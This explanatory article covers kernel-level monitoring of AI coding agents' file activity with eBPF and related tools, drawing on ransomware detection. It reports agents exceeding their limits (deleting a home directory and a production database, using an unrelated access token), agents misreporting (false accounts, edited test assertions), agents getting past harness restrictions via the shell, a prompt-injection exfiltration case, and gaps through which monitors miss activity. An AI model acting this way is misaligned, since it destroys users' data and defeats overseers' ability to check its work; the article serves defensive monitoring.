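# Kernel-level file monitoring of AI agents and what ransomware detection contributes to it

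## AI agents, the operating system and the damage to be caught

Kernel-level file monitoring of AI agents records, and sometimes blocks, the file operations that an agent's commands cause, at the point where the operating system carries them out. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing actions, such as shell commands, through surrounding software. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open, change or delete files. Many agents now work directly on people's own machines with the permissions of the person who started them, and some have destroyed files that their users wanted to keep. Security researchers have spent about a decade working on a related problem, detecting ransomware, and their detectors monitor much the same file operations.

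### From a tool call to a system call

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness runs the actions that the model requests and returns the results to it. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known harnesses. Each requested action, such as editing a file or running a command, is a tool call. After receiving the result, the model requests the next call, and a session can go through hundreds of these rounds before the task ends.

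*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, divides the tools for file access into built-in tools and a shell tool. The harness implements the built-in tools, so when the model calls one to edit a file, the harness can identify the file and log it. But the shell tool accepts any command line, and the harness only passes the string on.

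In one example in the paper, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file named `foo`. Codex wrote a long one-line shell script whose editing command was `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`. On a typical Linux machine, the harness starts a shell to run the script, and the shell starts `sed`, a text-editing program. `sed` then makes a series of system calls, which are requests to the kernel. An `open` call names the file, and the kernel checks permissions and returns a small number that identifies the open file in later calls. `read` calls fetch the old text. Another `open` call creates a temporary file beside the original, `write` calls fill it with the edited text, and a `rename` call gives it the original's name. The option `-i` stands for "in place", but `sed` actually replaces the original with a new file, so the old content is lost without any delete call.

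The log captures even less of a command's effect when the command starts a script. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine when a harness asks the user to approve it, although approval covers whatever code the script contains. Suppose the script makes the six calls below, which the paper works through for a directory `a/` containing the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

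| System call | Effect on the files |
|---|---|
| `open` on `a/x`, with the truncate flag | Cuts `a/x` to zero bytes |
| `write` | Puts new content into `a/x` |
| `unlink` on `a/y` | Deletes `a/y` |
| `rename` from `a/x` to `a/y` | The new content now has the name `y` |
| `mkdir` on `c/` | Creates a directory |
| `rename` from `a/` to `c/b/` | Moves the whole directory, with `z` in it |

Afterwards, `x` no longer exists, `y` has different content and `z` is in a different location. The harness log contains only the line "ran `python3 setup.py`", the script's printed output and an exit code of 0. Reading the script does not always show what happened on a given run, because scripts start other programs and take their paths from variables.

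The truncate flag empties a file before the script writes new content, so a crash in between leaves a zero-length file. The last `rename` moves everything below `a/` in a single call, whether that is one file or a million, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much has changed.

All six calls pass through the kernel regardless of the script's language. Linux can record them there with eBPF, which runs small pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The record is noisy because the Python interpreter opens many library files before it reaches the first line of the script. The record also doesn't show why a call was made, so deleting a stale build file and deleting the only copy of someone's thesis both appear as `unlink` calls, with different paths.

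### What ransomware does to a file

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a user's files and withholds the decryption key until the victim pays. In *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, Scaife, Carter and colleagues observed that criminals can produce new variants with trivial effort, which helps them get past conventional antivirus software. Their system, CryptoDrop, therefore gave early warning based on suspicious file activity. This approach is relevant to AI agents because a detector based on behaviour does not need to recognise the program.

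*Peeler* (2021), a ransomware detector built on Windows kernel events, lists four steps in the usual sequence: access, read, write, and overwrite or delete. One of its traces follows a sound file, `D_186.wav`. The ransomware opens the file, which is recorded as a FileCreate event. It then reads the content, recorded as two Read events, and writes the encrypted version to the same file, recorded as two Write events. When it renames the file, the trace shows a Rename, a FileDelete and another FileCreate event.

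Ransomware families differ in how they replace files with encrypted copies. Locky renames the original, then overwrites it with the encrypted data. WannaCry writes the encrypted data to a new file, renames that file and deletes the original. *CanCal* (2024), a detector for industrial sites, sorts variants into six modes by whether the ransomware overwrites the original, deletes it, or wrecks it before creating a new file, and by whether the encrypted files all receive one common suffix or random ones. The order of operations varies more than earlier researchers assumed. *DEFEAT* (2026) reports overwriting before and during the intermediate stages as well as at the end, double renames in variants of GoldenEye, and a delete-then-recreate pattern in Maze. Yet when the same study grouped ransomware by file behaviour, the average group spanned 7.3 families, so there seem to be a limited number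 of ways to replace a file with an encrypted copy.

All these variants use the calls from the table above, and so does `sed`. Apart from the encryption, `sed` reads, writes and renames a file much as WannaCry does. The two programs differ in what they write and how many files they touch. An agent that goes wrong may share only part of the ransomware pattern, because it has no reason to encrypt anything and can delete a directory without reading any of the files in it. How much of ransomware detection carries over to agents therefore depends on which part of the pattern a given detector relies on. Attackers can also evade detectors deliberately, but the failures considered here can occur without evasion: damage done before the alarm, lost events, harm done in a single call, and ordinary work that looks destructive.

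### What 290 public reports show

A runaway action is an action by an AI agent that has effects the user did not want. It can result from error, overreach or injected instructions. Injected instructions are text that someone has planted in a source such as a web page or project file, and that the model follows as if it came from the user. Deleting ten thousand files is not a runaway action if the user requested it.

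The best available collection of such cases comes from Zhong and colleagues, who describe their paper as the first systematic study of how agents misuse file access. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts, and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of software flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

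They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (demonstrated attack paths) and 83 weaknesses (flaws without demonstrated impact). To define the finer labels, they analysed 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290. Its labels for the first 100 served as a cross-check, while the other 190 had no earlier human labels. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went.

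The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the relevant fact is unknown. Writes made up 44% of the harmful operations. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes, or replaced real data with generated data. Deletions made up 39%, including deletions of entire drives and home directories. The other 17% were leaks of secrets such as API keys and SSH credentials. This split is fairly encouraging for a file monitor, since overwriting and deleting have to go through the kernel. Leaks are harder to catch because, although the kernel handles the `read` of a key file, programs with a legitimate use for the key also read it, and the harm happens when the content leaves the machine.

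In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project directory to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). While installing an add-on server, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, erasing every stored configuration and token. A monitor that watches only the project directory would miss such cases.

Of the cases with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable, with 23% ending in total loss and 17% in partial loss, typically of work the user had not yet committed to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

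The agents' accounts were little help to the users. Where the report gives the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. One announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Finding out what an agent did to the disk therefore requires a record that does not depend on the model's description.

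The paper assigns causes to the incidents in all 290 reports, and a report can have several. The model contributed to 168. Most often it took a wrong action (130 reports), by pursuing a different goal from the user's, widening the scope of the task, or misusing a tool. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as shorthand for the home directory, so the command deleted the home directory. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an instruction, and in 28 of those the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when it condensed a long session. Injected instructions played a part in 21 reports.

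The harness contributed to 218 reports, more than the model did, and this category is the most relevant to monitoring. In 77 reports, the shell let the agent bypass a restriction on the built-in tools, for example by using `cat` to read a blocked file. Harness makers respond with filters on command strings, and Codex ships 120 such rules in some 4,700 lines of code. But a filter against deletion has to cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file, and 52 reports involve filters that checked the command string but missed the command's effect. Sandboxes, which confine a command to certain files, appear in 41 reports. They blocked legitimate builds and test runs, which led people to switch them off, and they did not protect writable files inside the boundary. Fixed policies suited the work poorly in 130 reports. One Cursor user turned off delete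 protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Users' review of agent actions was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the harness to approve everything, often after too many approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

The harness failures are a good reason to monitor effects in the kernel instead of command text, since many ways of writing a deletion can result in the same `unlink` call. But they do not show that the kernel record is enough. Several agents in the study were supposed to fix the code but instead changed the assertions in a test so that it would pass. The kernel records this as a small write to a project file by a program that is allowed to edit it.

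The study's 290 reports over two years do not yield a rate of incidents, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 97 reports on Claude Code and 28 on Copilot do not rank the two products either, because the counts also depend on how many people use each one and where they go to complain. The percentages are probably biased too. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to post about it, so 40% is likely too high an estimate for mishaps in general. Silent leaks are likely under-represented, because a victim who never notices a leak files no report. The same selection partly explains the finding that 83% of users noticed the harm at once. About a quarter of the 207 cases behind the impact figures are exploits, many of them staged to prove a point. The researchers searched for misuse of files, so their sample cannot show how much of the damage done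 by agents involves files.

### Deletions on the machine and beyond it

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in the temporary directory `/tmp`, and asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up afterwards. Fable set up a second copy of itself to review the script's safety. Anthropic's harness classed the work as risky and switched to older models, ending with Opus 4.8, which ran the test. 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, explains that the model had correctly marked `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous targets, but made the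 error of using the same variable for the test and the final cleanup. Guillemot tried to stop the deletion but was too late. `/tmp` was left intact. In a post reproduced by Campbell (2026), Guillemot wrote that the test ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything below it, on the home directory to try out a sandbox, and that "The sandbox didn't work." Part of the data was recovered from Git, session logs and other sources.

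A file monitor could have registered this loss. `rm -rf` works through a directory tree and makes a separate delete call for each file, so a loss on this scale produces many kernel calls while it is still going on. These calls are more dependable here than the command text, because they have to identify actual files, while a command that takes its target from a variable may not contain the path.

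A report from the following month shows how wanted and unwanted deletions can mix in such a trail. Its details call for some caution because they come from a single Reddit post, since deleted. Claude Code was clearing out a test copy of a project on a Windows machine, and the copy contained 614 junctions, which are folders that merely point to another location. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated them as real folders and followed them into the live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the cleanup script that deleted the files. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) gives the fullest count, with about 55,550 files deleted in under two minutes, of which some 7,300 were meant to go and 48,218 were not. That is roughly 500 files a second. The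 file contents stored in the local Git repository were also deleted, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

No file monitor on the developer's machine could have followed the deletion of the production database at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, to fix the problem, and that the volume held the production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, adds that the agent found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS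 had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

The destructive command was a single web request, sent with the ordinary tool `curl`. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the company's servers accepted the request as they would one from any authorised script. On the developer's machine, the kernel handled a `read` of the file containing the token, the start of `curl` and a network connection. The deletion took place on Railway's computers, and no local file disappeared. Railway later recovered the data and changed its interface so that a deletion can be reversed for 48 hours.

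## Recording file activity with eBPF

When an agent deletes files on the machine where it runs, eBPF can record the deletions without changing the harness or the programs the agent starts. The name stands for extended Berkeley Packet Filter because eBPF originated as a filter for network packets, but eBPF programs can now run at many other points in the kernel.

### From source code to an event record

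Developers usually write an eBPF program in a restricted form of C and compile it into bytecode, which uses a simple instruction set. A privileged process then submits the bytecode to the kernel. Since a bug inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, a component called the verifier checks the program before the kernel loads it.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's control flow and rejects loops and instructions that can never run. It then simulates the program from the first instruction along the possible paths and tracks what each register could contain. It rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it or uses a pointer outside the memory the program is allowed to access. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a ban only on loops without a fixed limit, so the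 rule on loops seems to have loosened since the documentation was written.

The kernel translates an accepted program into native machine instructions, and the process that loaded it attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where the program will run. Suppose the hook is on `unlink` and a script deletes `a/y`. When the script's call reaches the hook, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which reads the process number, the time and the path. The program may also update a map, a key-value store that keeps data between events. It then reserves space for a record in the ring buffer (a fixed-size queue), fills in the record and commits it. Outside the kernel, an ordinary process (the reader) takes the record from the queue and writes it to a log or passes it to a detector.

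This kind of monitoring is asynchronous. The script does not wait for the reader, so `a/y` is usually gone by the time the reader receives the deletion event. eBPF programs on LSM hooks can block an operation, but the hooks described below are used only for observation.

### What each kind of hook can observe

Tracepoints are places in the kernel that its developers marked for tracing. Each system call has one at its entry, which provides the arguments, and one at its exit, which provides the return value. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) describes a recorder that uses only these tracepoints, because most Linux distributions enable them by default. But the entry tracepoint provides only what the calling program passed in. For a `write` call, that is the number of the open file, a memory address and a length, with no path. The recorder therefore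 has to follow calls such as `open`, `dup` and `close` to work out which file a number such as 3 refers to at a given moment. This is partly why eAudit logs 80 different system calls.

Kprobes can go almost anywhere in the kernel. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, explains that the kernel overwrites the start of the chosen instruction with a breakpoint. When a processor reaches the breakpoint, the kernel saves the registers, runs the attached handler, executes a copy of the original instruction and continues. Kprobes can therefore monitor internal functions such as `vfs_write`, which receives the kernel's own object for the open file instead of a file descriptor number. But compilers sometimes copy a short function's code into its callers, and a kprobe on the function misses those copies. Internal functions can also change from one kernel version to the next.

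A return probe, or kretprobe, runs when a function finishes. The kernel replaces the function's return address with the address of its own code, and needs a storage slot for each call in progress. If all the slots are in use, the kernel skips the probe and adds one to a counter named `nmissed`. By default there are twice as many slots as processors, with a minimum of ten. A busy machine can therefore lose events before they reach the ring buffer.

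The newer fentry and fexit hooks also attach to the start and end of kernel functions, but they use a mechanism close to a plain function call, which has less overhead than a breakpoint. An fexit program receives both the arguments and the return value, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_TRACING*, so it does not need to save the arguments in a map. These hooks have been available on ordinary PC processors since Linux 5.5 and on 64-bit ARM processors since 6.0, according to eBPF Docs.

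A recorder needs a hook that runs when a call returns, because the call can fail. Bootlin's *Bouncing on trampolines to run eBPF programs* includes an example program that runs at the entry of the kernel's file-opening function and reports every attempt to open a file. When Python starts, many of those attempts are for files that do not exist, because Python looks for each library in several directories. A hook at the entry of `unlink` would count a deletion even if the kernel then refused it for lack of permission. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a file tracker for AI agents, accepts a read or write only if it moved at least one byte, and a rename only if it returned zero. With tracepoints, the recorder still has to save the path at entry, because the exit tracepoint does not supply it.

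### Counting writes and deletions

The following pseudocode counts successful writes and deletions for each process and sends a single record when the total reaches 100 within a second.

```
on exit from a write or unlink call:
    if the call failed: stop
    pid = current process number
    c   = counts[pid]
    if c is missing, or now - c.start > 1 second:
        c = {start: now, writes: 0, deletions: 0}
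    if the call was a write: c.writes += 1
    else:                    c.deletions += 1
    counts[pid] = c
    if c.writes + c.deletions == 100:
        send {pid, now, c.writes, c.deletions} to the ring buffer
```

`counts` is a map. The counting happens inside the kernel, so the reader receives one record instead of a hundred.

This short program needs several fixes before it is useful. `write` also sends text to terminals and data to network connections, so the program has to check that the target is a regular file, or a test run that prints a lot of output will trigger it. The program should also count truncating `open` calls and any `rename` that replaces an existing file, or it will miss replacements like the one that `sed -i` makes. Because the window restarts, a process can make 99 changes at the end of one second and 99 at the start of the next without producing a record. If a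 shell script starts a new `rm` for every file, each of those processes has a count of one, so the monitor has to add up the counts of all the processes that belong to the same agent.

In *Ransomware Detection Using Machine Learning in the Linux Kernel*, Brodzik, Malec-Kruszyński and colleagues (2024) built a fuller version that counted opens, reads, writes, creations, deletions and renames for each process. To limit the volume of data, it recorded only events in protected directories or from processes that had touched those directories before. Such a filter can miss harm done by agents, which often reaches beyond the project directory.

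Brodzik and colleagues also compared making the decision inside and outside the kernel. Their decision tree took 115 nanoseconds on average as an eBPF program, 818 as a C program outside the kernel and 167,183 in Python. The restrictions of eBPF limited them to small models and required them to use fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic.

### strace, the audit system and fanotify

Linux had other ways to record file activity before eBPF. `strace`, a debugging tool, prints the system calls that a program makes and, optionally, those of its child processes. The kernel pauses the program at the entry and exit of each call while `strace` reads the details. `strace` is convenient for finding out what one command did, but these pauses make it too slow to leave running on an agent all day.

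The Linux audit system checks system calls against a list of rules and sends records of those that match to a background program, `auditd`. In tests by Sekar and colleagues on a two-core laptop processor, it lost no events, but it slowed a simulated mail server to about an eighth of its normal speed and a script that repeatedly starts a small program to about a fifth. Its records averaged 850 bytes, compared with 17 for eAudit, and three minutes of the mail server test produced 26 GB of them. Microsoft has replaced `auditd` with eBPF as an event source for its Defender security product on Linux. One reason it gives is that eBPF has lower overhead when monitoring file opens and reads.

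fanotify is an interface made for file monitoring, and virus scanners use it. A program marks files, directories or whole filesystems and receives events with the process number attached. It can also hold up an attempt to open or read a file until it has approved it. For an after-the-fact record, fanotify is simpler than eBPF and needs no hooks on internal functions. Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)* lists its limits. A mark on a directory does not cover the directories below it, and a program that adds marks as new subdirectories appear can miss whatever happens in them first. Marking the whole filesystem avoids that problem. The kernel may also merge consecutive events from one process on one file, which makes fanotify less suitable for counting writes. On a network filesystem, it misses changes made from other machines.

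### Changes that a system call record misses

Some ordinary software, including some databases and linkers, changes files without making a `write` call that a recorder could capture. A program can use `mmap` to make a file's content appear as part of its own memory, then edit it with ordinary processor instructions. The kernel copies the changed parts to disk later. According to the Linux man-pages, fanotify does not report these changes either. A recorder can log the `mmap` call itself, including whether the program requested write access, and mark the file as possibly changed. But the call does not show whether the file actually changed, or by how much.

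Programs that need fast input and output may use io_uring, which lets them place requests in a queue shared with the kernel and can submit a whole batch with one system call. The kernel then reads, writes, renames or deletes files without the usual system calls, so tracepoints on `write` and `unlink` never fire. Cui and colleagues say their tracker cannot follow io_uring or memory-mapped files. eAudit's list of 80 calls includes `mmap` but nothing from io_uring. Hooks on internal functions that io_uring and ordinary system calls share can close part of this gap, but they need checking against each new kernel version.

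Paths cause a different problem, because the file a path refers to can change. After the script in the earlier example moved `a/` to `c/b/`, an earlier log entry for `a/z` refers to the file now at `c/b/z`. A program that opened the file before the move can also keep writing to it through the same file descriptor. Relative paths such as `../foo` depend on the process's current directory, so the recorder has to log directory changes too.

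A monitor can follow a file through renames by recording its inode, the kernel's internal identifier for the file, which stays the same when the name changes. But `sed -i` puts a new inode under the old name. A monitor that followed only the inode would keep tracking the discarded original and miss the file that the user still calls `foo`. It needs both the path and the inode to describe what happened to a user's file.

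The last gap is file activity that other processes carry out as a result of an agent's work. An agent can ask a service that is already running, such as a database server or Docker's background process, to change files for it. The kernel records these changes in full, but under the service's process ID, and the service is not a child of the agent. Cui and colleagues recorded a milder case, in which an independent polling service read a file the agent had produced tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. A monitor that follows only the agent's child processes would miss both kinds of activity.

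### How a full buffer loses events

The ring buffer has a fixed size, which must be a power of two, and all processors share it. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* specifies that an attempt to reserve space fails immediately if the buffer is full. The file operation still goes ahead, but its record is lost.

A 256 KiB buffer has room for 2,048 records if each takes up 128 bytes, including the 8-byte header the buffer adds. If events arrive at 100,000 a second and the reader stalls, the buffer fills in about 20 milliseconds. A reader on a busy machine can easily wait that long for a processor or the disk.

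If the reader is merely slow, the time to fill the buffer is its capacity divided by the difference between the arrival rate and the reading rate. A reader that handles 80,000 events a second falls behind by 20,000 a second, and the buffer lasts about 0.1 seconds. Enlarging it to 16 MiB extends this to 6.6 seconds. Once the buffer is full, one event in five is lost, whatever the buffer's size. Sekar and colleagues also found in practice that a larger buffer reduced losses in short runs but not in long ones. The documentation of *go-audit*, a program that reads records from the audit system, similarly advises users who get buffer errors that a larger buffer may help, but that it is best to reduce the amount of data.

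The program that reads the events can be the bottleneck. Brodzik and colleagues measured 167 microseconds for a decision in Python. At that speed, a program that makes one decision per event handles about 6,000 events a second. If 100,000 events arrived each second, it would miss 94% of them.

Losses are most likely during a mass file operation because events arrive faster just as the reader slows down. The reader competes with the operation for processor time, and for disk access if it writes its log to the same disk. Some destructive operations are too slow to cause losses. The cleanup script that followed junctions into live files deleted roughly 500 files a second. Even at ten records per file, a reader written in C should keep up with the resulting 5,000 events a second. The risk is greater when many processes work in parallel, or when a build or test run is already filling the buffer.

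A full buffer rejects new records and keeps the old ones, so the log tends to preserve the start of a burst and miss parts of the rest. An alarm can still work, because the eBPF program keeps the counts in the pseudocode above in a map, which it updates even when the buffer is full, and it can retry sending its alert at a later event. But a list of the destroyed files, which the user needs for recovery, may be missing files whose records were rejected.

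The user should at least be able to tell that the list is incomplete. fanotify puts an overflow event in its queue whenever it drops an event, although the example program in its manual ignores the overflow event. The eBPF ring buffer doesn't record drops, so the eBPF program has to check for failed reservations and count them in a map. Without that count, a gap in the log looks the same as a period with no file activity.

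### Measured losses

Sekar and colleagues measured how often existing recorders lose events, and their results show that using eBPF does not by itself prevent loss. Their most relevant workload is PostMark, the simulated mail server, which creates and deletes many files. With a single copy running, two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, lost about 66% and 98% of the file creations and deletions, respectively. On a 12-core machine under heavier loads, the widely used tool sysdig lost about 60% of events on PostMark and over 95% in its worst case. Tetragon and Tracee, two security tools based on eBPF, lost about 90% on PostMark, though Sekar and colleagues doubt that their designers intended complete logging.

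eAudit lost nothing in these tests, even with a program that generated about 17 million system calls a second. It gets there by batching. Each processor collects *p* records in a small buffer of its own before it moves them to the shared ring buffer, and the kernel wakes the reader only once every *w* batches. If queueing a batch takes time *t<sub>q</sub>* and waking the reader takes *t<sub>s</sub>*, the cost per event is

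(*t<sub>q</sub>* + *t<sub>s</sub>*/*w*) / *p*.

On the 12-core machine, *t<sub>q</sub>* was about 0.8 microseconds and *t<sub>s</sub>* about 2.9. Without batching (*p* = *w* = 1), each event takes 3.7 microseconds, which limits the recorder to about 270,000 events a second. With eAudit's settings of *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, the time per event falls to about 0.01 microseconds. Small records also help. When Sekar and colleagues padded theirs with 128 extra bytes, the system began to drop data under the heaviest load.

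Zhao and colleagues later tested eAudit on virtual machines with 36 logical processors, using 16 threads and 30 runs per test. They compared it with their own eBPF recorder, Nitro, and with QuickLog2, which adds cryptographic signatures to the Linux audit system.

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostMark | 93.9% lost | 1.9% lost | 0.4% lost |
| Listing file names with `find` | 98.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
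| Reads and writes in a tight loop | 98.0% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

eAudit's perfect score did not carry over to the larger machine, which is no great surprise, as Sekar and colleagues had warned that more processors might call for further changes. The poor results for QuickLog2 do not contradict their finding that `auditd` lost nothing, because they ran the unmodified program under a single-threaded load. For coding agents, the compilation result is probably the most representative of normal work, and there both eBPF recorders kept everything. The other workloads are stress tests, closer to what happens when something goes wrong on a large scale.

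Batching delays the records. In eAudit, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records can be waiting in memory on a machine with *N* processors, or 2,000 with the settings above and 12 processors. To limit the delay, eAudit sends on each processor's batch after at most 16 milliseconds, or sooner if it contains enough important calls (by default, eight deletions or renames). Nitro batches for longer to be more efficient. It moves records to the ring buffer every 200 milliseconds and from there to the reader every second, so a record can take about 1.2 seconds to arrive. That delay is fine for a log that someone will read the next day, but at 500 deletions a second, about 600 files could be gone before an alarm that depended on the reader received its first record.

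## Linking file activity to an agent and its task

Agents share a developer's machine with editors, build tools and backup programs, which also delete files all day. If `python3 setup.py` deletes `a/y`, the kernel records only that `python3` deleted it. To make sense of that record, the user has to know which agent started the process and which instruction the agent was following. The kernel can help to identify the agent, because it records which process created which. But it has no record of the instruction, which exists only as text that the harness and the model exchange.

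### Matching model traffic to kernel events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines two streams of data. The first is the prompts and responses between the harness and the model. The harness encrypts this traffic, usually by calling the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` in an encryption library. AgentSight attaches uprobes to these functions to copy the text before encryption or after decryption. Uprobes work like kprobes but on functions in ordinary programs. The second stream is kernel events such as program starts, file opens and network connections. An eBPF filter passes on only the events from the agent and its descendant processes.

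AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to link a response to the events that follow it:

- **Process ancestry.** It records each new process and its parent, which connects a command's child processes to the agent.
- **Time.** It associates a response with events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after it.
- **Matching arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.

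Suppose the model responds with the command `python3 setup.py`, and a shell starts 50 milliseconds later with that command in its arguments. The timing and the matching text both link the shell to the response. Four seconds later, the script deletes `a/y`. The deletion falls outside the time window, and `a/y` doesn't appear in the response, but the process that deleted it descends from the shell, which links the deletion to the response.

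Ancestry is probably the main way to link file damage to an agent, since commands usually run for much longer than the half-second window. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed the tool calls in 144 software tasks and found that shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds and calls to sub-agents about 18. If the harness waits for the user to approve a command, even the command's start can fall outside the window.

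AgentSight then passes the linked events to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model works asynchronously and returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

In tests with Claude Code, AgentSight added 0.4% to the time for compiling a repository, 3.4% for reading and summarising one, and 4.9% for writing code. Each figure comes from three runs with the tool and three without, which is very few for tasks whose length depends on what the model does. AgentCgroup reports three runs of one task that took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. AgentSight's 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, so it could easily be due to chance.

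The AgentSight paper also has three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions, with high confidence, as not fitting its task. In the second, an agent kept running a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, the trace showed six sub-agents waiting for each other's file locks while working on one repository.

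These cases show only that the tool can produce a useful trace. Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the second model flags harmless sessions, or how many links between responses and events were wrong or missing. None of the cases involved an agent destroying files by mistake.

eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, the documentation for a 2026 release of the tool, lists file creation, writes, truncation, renaming and deletion among the recorded events. By August 2026 the tool had reached version 1.0.29, and eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* describes support for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other harnesses on Linux. The eBPF probes need root privileges. They cannot capture usable model traffic from Cursor, so the tool reads Cursor's own session files instead. It also relies on harness session files on Windows and macOS. In these cases the user gets a convenient summary, but it is not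 independent of the harness.

A monitor that can read the model traffic still has to work out which words came from the user. Some harnesses put tool output into messages labelled as the user's, and that output may contain injected instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Argus, which accepts text as the user's instruction only if the same text arrived through the command line, the terminal or standard input, or a local connection that the administrator has configured. eBPF programs record this input separately as it reaches the harness.

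### Following a mark through processes and files

AgentSight's filter discards events from programs outside the agent's process tree, so it loses the trail when such a program reads a file the agent wrote. Agent-Warden, the file tracker by Cui and colleagues, handles this case by putting a mark on the agent's process and passing it on by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that created it, and keeps the mark when it loads a different program.
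2. When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file gets the mark.
3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

In the notation of the paper, *τ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if process or file *i* has the mark and 0 if it does not. For an event through which *i* may have influenced *j*, the rules amount to

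*τ<sub>j</sub>* ← *τ<sub>j</sub>* ∨ *τ<sub>i</sub>*,

where ∨ means "or". For a write, *i* is the process and *j* the file, and for a read it is the other way round. No event changes a 1 back to a 0. A rename changes no marks, because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the inode.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a short sequence in which an agent's file reaches an unrelated program.

| Event | Effect on the marks |
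|---|---|
| The agent starts the script `agent_task.sh` | The script inherits the mark |
| The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | The file gets the mark |
| The script runs `mv`, which renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | The file keeps the mark |
| `file_monitor.sh`, a script that runs independently of the agent, starts `cat` | Neither process has the mark |
| `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | `cat` gets the mark |
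| `cat` exits | `file_monitor.sh` gets the mark |

Langfuse, a tool that records events inside the agent's own software, did not connect `file_monitor.sh` to the agent. The same rules also handle `sed -i`, because `sed` gets the mark when it reads a marked file and passes the mark to the new inode when it writes.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden's two ways of storing the marks on two types of processor. The expected chain appeared in all 30 runs of each of the four configurations, which is good evidence that the program applies its rules consistently to one fixed sequence. But the expected chain came from those same rules, so the test does not show how many false links the tool would produce in a day of ordinary work.

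A synthetic test measured the overhead by repeating process starts, reads, writes and renames 1,000 times. On the faster processor, the two averages were 0.2% and 1.1%, both smaller than the variation between rounds. On the slower one, both were 3.5%.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth rule creates links where no data has passed, because a parent may ignore its child's output. In the example, `file_monitor.sh` gets the mark even if it discards the output of `cat`, and so does every file it writes afterward. The researchers accepted this to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes.

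A more basic gap for accidental damage is that Agent-Warden does not track `unlink`. This should be easy to fix with a hook on `unlink` that checks whether the calling process has the mark and records the path.

### A label for each request

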